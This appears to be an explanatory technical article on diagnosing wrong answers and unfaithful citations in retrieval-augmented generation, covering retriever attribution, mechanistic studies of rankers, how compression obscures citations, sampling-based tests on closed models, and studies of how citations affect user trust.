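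Suppose the model received only the top five passages, and passage A, which gives the bridge's opening year, wasn't among them. Retrieving 100 passages could show that A ranked sixth and just missed the cutoff. If A still didn't appear, the collection might not contain it, or the software might have split the document so that "It opened in 1932" ended up in a chunk without the bridge's name.

If A does appear in the longer list, the next step is to find out which words determined its rank. Sudhi and colleagues explain vector-based retrievers by deleting one word of a passage at a time and measuring how far its similarity to the question falls:

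w_i = cos(q, d) − cos(q, d without word i)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. The results are also rescaled. Suppose passage A's similarity to the question is 0.80, and it falls to 0.62 when the bridge's name is removed from the passage but only to 0.79 when "1932" is removed. Then the retriever matched the passage mainly on the name. The answer depends on the year, but the year hardly affects retrieval because the question doesn't contain it.

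The explanations were 64.7% complete when compared with the words users marked as important for retrieval. This score measures only plausibility, since a correct explanation would score badly if the retriever had matched a passage on a word users would not have marked. Sudhi and colleagues also acknowledge that deleting single words ignores how embedding models, which produce the vectors, are trained. For explanations of the generated answers, users preferred a method that used the model's internals, rating it 3.98 for completeness and 4.04 for correctness, compared with 3.42 and 3.45 for the model-agnostic version.

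This procedure explains why a passage scored well. To explain why A missed the cutoff, the operator has to compare it with the passage that took its place:

margin = cos(q, A) − cos(q, D)

where D is the passage in fifth place. Suppose the user asked when the designer's best-known bridge opened, A scored 0.61, and D, a biography of the designer, scored 0.64. If deleting "designer's" from the question changes the scores to 0.66 and 0.52, that word had pushed A below D. This test needs only one new vector for each deleted word, because the stored passage vectors stay the same.

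Rewording the question may retrieve the missing passage, but it can also retrieve misleading ones. In *MEGAMEM*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that searches large company archives and answers with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Searching with several versions of each question recovered 13 of 33 targets that the basic search had missed. But the system also answered five of 16 questions that had no answer in the archive, all of which it had correctly declined before. The improvement in retrieval is also uncertain, because in a separate comparison the system found the same share of required documents with and without rewording.

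### Interventions inside the ranker

BM25, the word-matching formula, needs no special method to explain its scores, because each score is a sum over the words in the question:

score = Σ_t IDF(t) × tf × (k + 1) / (tf + k × (1 − b + b × L))

Here tf is the number of times word t occurs in the passage, IDF(t) is higher for rarer words, L is the passage's length divided by the average length, and k and b are constants. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and longer passages score lower.

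Neural rankers have no such formula, so researchers have looked inside them for parts of it. Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024), in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, adapted activation patching to TAS-B, a six-layer model that converts questions and passages into vectors separately. They made two versions of each passage, one ending with an extra word from the question, such as "snowfall", and the other with a filler word. They copied activations from the model's run on the higher-scoring version into its run on the other, and measured how much of the score difference this restored.

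Patching four of the 72 attention heads restored the full difference. In two of these heads, the added word attended mainly to other copies of itself, as it would if the heads were counting repetitions. But the four heads had almost no effect on the lowest-ranked passages, and the researchers found no important heads when they removed words instead of adding them.

van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, repeated the experiment on the same model and found three of the four heads. Patching these heads raised the scores of top-ranked passages when the extra word was at the end, but lowered them when it was at the beginning. The role of a head therefore depended on the word's position, even in this small model.

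Rerankers often read the question and passage together. In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) used path patching to trace how a 12-layer model of this kind computes its scores. Early heads match words in the question with identical or similar words in the passage, and later heads treat these matches differently depending on how rare the word is. The heads that passed on the effect of an extra "Quebec" also passed on the effect of a related word such as "Toronto". A reranker like this might give partial credit to a passage about a different bridge.

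Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026), in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, studied a much larger ranker, RankLLaMA-7B. They kept the fine-tuned attention weights in some layers and restored the original ones in the rest. Keeping them in six consecutive layers within layers 10–18 preserved more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. But the MLP layers stayed fine-tuned, so some of that improvement may be due to them. The test also used wrong passages chosen at random, which are easier to reject than the closely related ones that cause real errors.

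These studies show what kinds of signal a ranker uses, but not why A ranked sixth for one question. Deleting words is a faster way to find that out. Patching makes more sense for a team that owns the ranker and keeps seeing the same failure. *MechIR* (2025) provides software for patching.

### When compression replaces the source

Systems often shorten the retrieved text before the model sees it, which can improve the citations while making the answers worse. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ASQA and on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. On ASQA, a reranker that kept about 20% of the text raised citation precision from 0.51 to 0.69, but a score for how many of the expected answers appeared fell from 0.34 to 0.25.

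Summarising causes a different problem, because the model then cites text that the compressor wrote. Suppose the compressor incorrectly summarises passage A as "The bridge opened in 1923", and the model answers "1923 [1]", citing this summary. The summary supports the answer, and removing it may well change the answer, so the citation would pass both tests. Someone would have to compare the summary with A to find the error.

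Mody scored each citation once against the text the model received and once against the original passages. The table shows citation precision when the compressors could keep at most 25% of the text.

| Compression | ASQA, text received | ASQA, original passages | QASPER, text received | QASPER, original passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Selecting sentences | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
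| Deleting tokens (LLMLingua-2) | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Writing a summary (RECOMP) | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

Anyone who checked only the text the model received would conclude that summaries greatly improve citations, a mistake Mody calls "attribution laundering". RECOMP also compressed far more than necessary, keeping about 8% of the text on ASQA and 1.5% on QASPER.

The summaries had no links to their sources, so Mody had to search for them. For each summary, an entailment model judged whether any one of the ten most similar source sentences implied the whole summary. On ASQA, it found such a sentence for 41% of the summaries on average, and citations to the others received no credit. An accurate summary that combined two sentences could easily fail this test, so the figure of 0.12 doesn't mean that 88% of the citations were false.

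A second entailment model, tested on 100 ASQA questions, gave similar scores of 0.78 and 0.13. Nobody has compared either model's judgements with those of human readers, so it is safer to conclude that the summaries made most citations impossible to verify automatically.

A system can avoid this problem by keeping the links. Song and colleagues built one that searches short, model-written notes about each passage, and every note records its source. Before answering, the system replaces the notes with the original passages. With a 10-million-token archive, GPT-5.4 was right 86.5% of the time with the passages and 21% with only the notes. The notes were good enough for finding passages but left out details that the answers needed.

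### Two causes of the same wrong answer

Suppose the model answers "1923 [C]", although the bridge opened in 1932 and passage C contains no date. There are at least two possible causes:

- **Missing passage.** The retriever missed A and B, so the prompt contains only C. The model gives "1923" a probability of 0.45 and "1932" a probability of 0.30.
- **Overridden passage.** The prompt contains A and C, but the model has a strong false memory. It gives "1923" a probability of 0.90 without A and 0.70 with it. The probability of "1932" rises from 0.04 to 0.25 when A is present, which isn't enough to change the answer.

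The table shows what each test would find if the model always gives its most likely answer.

| Test | Missing passage | Overridden passage | Separates them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does C support "1923"? | No | No | No |
| Remove any one passage | Still "1923" | Still "1923" | No |
| Remove every passage | Still "1923" | Still "1923" | No |
| Leave-one-out scores for "1923" | C: 0 | A: −0.20, C: 0 | Yes |
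| Search the prompt for "1932" | Absent | Present | Yes |
| Give the model only passage A | "1932" | Still "1923" | Yes |

Provenance tests don't distinguish the two cases either, because both answers came from memory. A detector might reasonably flag both, but the operator would need to fix the retriever in one case and the way the model uses its passages in the other. Value substitution in its usual form doesn't apply, since it requires a number that appears in both the answer and the passages, and "1923" appears in neither prompt.

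Removal tests that compare only the answer text fail because passage A is either already absent or too weak to change the answer. Supplying A alone works because it tests whether the model can answer correctly when it has the evidence. If the answer is still "1923", the operator can run the question without any passages. Getting "1923" again suggests that the model's memory overrode A, while a different answer suggests that the model misread A. If A alone produces "1932" but A and C together don't, C is probably interfering.

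Song and colleagues ran a similar test on 400 questions. As the archive grew from 20 million to 250 million tokens, accuracy with retrieved passages fell from 84.0% to 73.5% in one version of their system. When they gave GPT-5.4 the documents the benchmark lists as correct, accuracy stayed at about 82%. The larger archive therefore mainly made retrieval harder. But about 18% of the answers were wrong even with the listed documents, so the averages don't show whether retrieval caused a particular wrong answer.

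### Checking the citation and deciding whether to look inside

The citation of C is incorrect in both cases, but this doesn't show why the model wrote "1923". The model may have cited C only because it mentions the bridge, which is the kind of entity matching that van Dort and Heuss found. An operator can test this by replacing C with another passage that mentions the bridge but contains nothing about its history.

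If the model had instead answered "1923 [A]" because A contained a misprint, the document would need correcting. Value substitution would show whether the answer follows the documents.

Internal analysis is rarely worth the effort for one wrong answer. It needs an open-weight model, carefully matched prompts and often thousands of runs, and which components it finds may depend on the chosen metric. In the second bridge case, patching might show which heads carry "1932" forward from A. But the operator doesn't need to know this to try the obvious fixes, such as a stricter instruction, a different model or a separate check of the answer against the passages.

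Internal analysis is more worthwhile when the same fault recurs across many questions, simpler fixes have failed and the operator can change the model. In one model, for example, scaling the components that affect citation restored most of the missing citations.

### When a closed model returns only text

An operator who runs their own retriever but sends prompts to a closed model can still do most of this diagnosis. They can inspect the retriever, reranker, compressor and final prompt, and they can add, remove, edit or reorder passages. The test by Song and colleagues used a closed model and needed no probabilities.

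Without token probabilities, however, detecting weak effects takes many samples. In the overridden case, passage A raises the chance of "1932" from 0.04 to 0.25. Showing this reliably would take about 50 sampled answers per prompt, compared with about a dozen in the missing-passage case. Even if "1932" never appears in 20 runs, its true rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence).

People who use a public search assistant have fewer options because they usually can't see or change everything the model received. They can open the cited page and look for the claim. They can also paste the relevant text into a new conversation with search turned off and ask again. If the answer is now correct, the assistant may not have received that text the first time, although the two conversations may differ in other ways, such as hidden instructions.

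Outsiders can't use gradients, activation patching or attribution graphs on a closed model, but they can still use an open model to check whether the retrieved passages support the closed model's answer.

### Reporting the result

A useful report specifies the question the test answered, the unit that changed, the number of runs and the uncertainty. For the missing-passage case, it might look like this:

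> We tested whether supplying passage A would correct the answer. With passage C alone, the model answered "1932" in 6 of 20 runs (95% interval: 15% to 52%). With A added, it answered "1932" in 18 of 20 runs (70% to 97%). We changed whole passages, so we can't tell from this test which sentence mattered or how the model used it.

The diagnostic report should also give the model version, the sampling settings and the exact prompts, because a provider may update a closed model. If the operator tried many edits before finding one that worked, the report needs to include how many were tried and the result of a fresh test of the chosen edit.

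Readers often trust explanations for poor reasons. In an experiment with 4,927 US participants, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that reference links increased trust in AI search results even when the links were invented or broken. Highlighting uncertain text reduced trust. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether the model's confidence is high or low, but participants saw either only low-confidence highlights or a mixture, so the effect of high-confidence highlights alone remains unknown.

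In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. Citations increased trust overall, though participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. According to the paper's abstract, even random citations increased trust. However, when participants had checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. Participants checked citations in only 9.8% of the answers that had them, even though hovering over a link counted as checking.

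Even the relevant citations in this experiment played no part in producing the answers, because the software searched the web for them after the chatbot had finished writing. Citations can therefore increase trust without being faithful. *Search Arena* (2025), an analysis of which search-based answers users prefer, found that irrelevant citations were linked to preference almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29).

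Sources can still help people who use them to check an answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 participants difficult factual questions along with a model's answers. Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Li and Aral's results, because Li and Aral measured how much people trusted a response, not whether they could tell good answers from bad ones.

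The most relevant comparison for a diagnostic report is in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). Participants judged answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Some participants had the full article, some had the three most relevant paragraphs, and some had an explanation by a language model. Participants with the paragraphs judged faster than those with the full article, and about as accurately. The explanations were also quick to use, but they made participants less likely to notice errors. The researchers had prompted the model to justify each answer, so a more critical explanation might do better.

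This is a good reason to include the relevant passage in the report rather than only the model's account of it. Irons and colleagues suggest that the full document may be even better for complicated answers.

More detail may not change what readers do, though. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that breaks answers about research papers into separate claims and links them to evidence. The interface lowered participants' trust in the model but didn't change how much they relied on it. If a diagnosis shows that a system is giving wrong answers, warning its users may not be enough, so the operator may need to withhold those answers until the fault is fixed.
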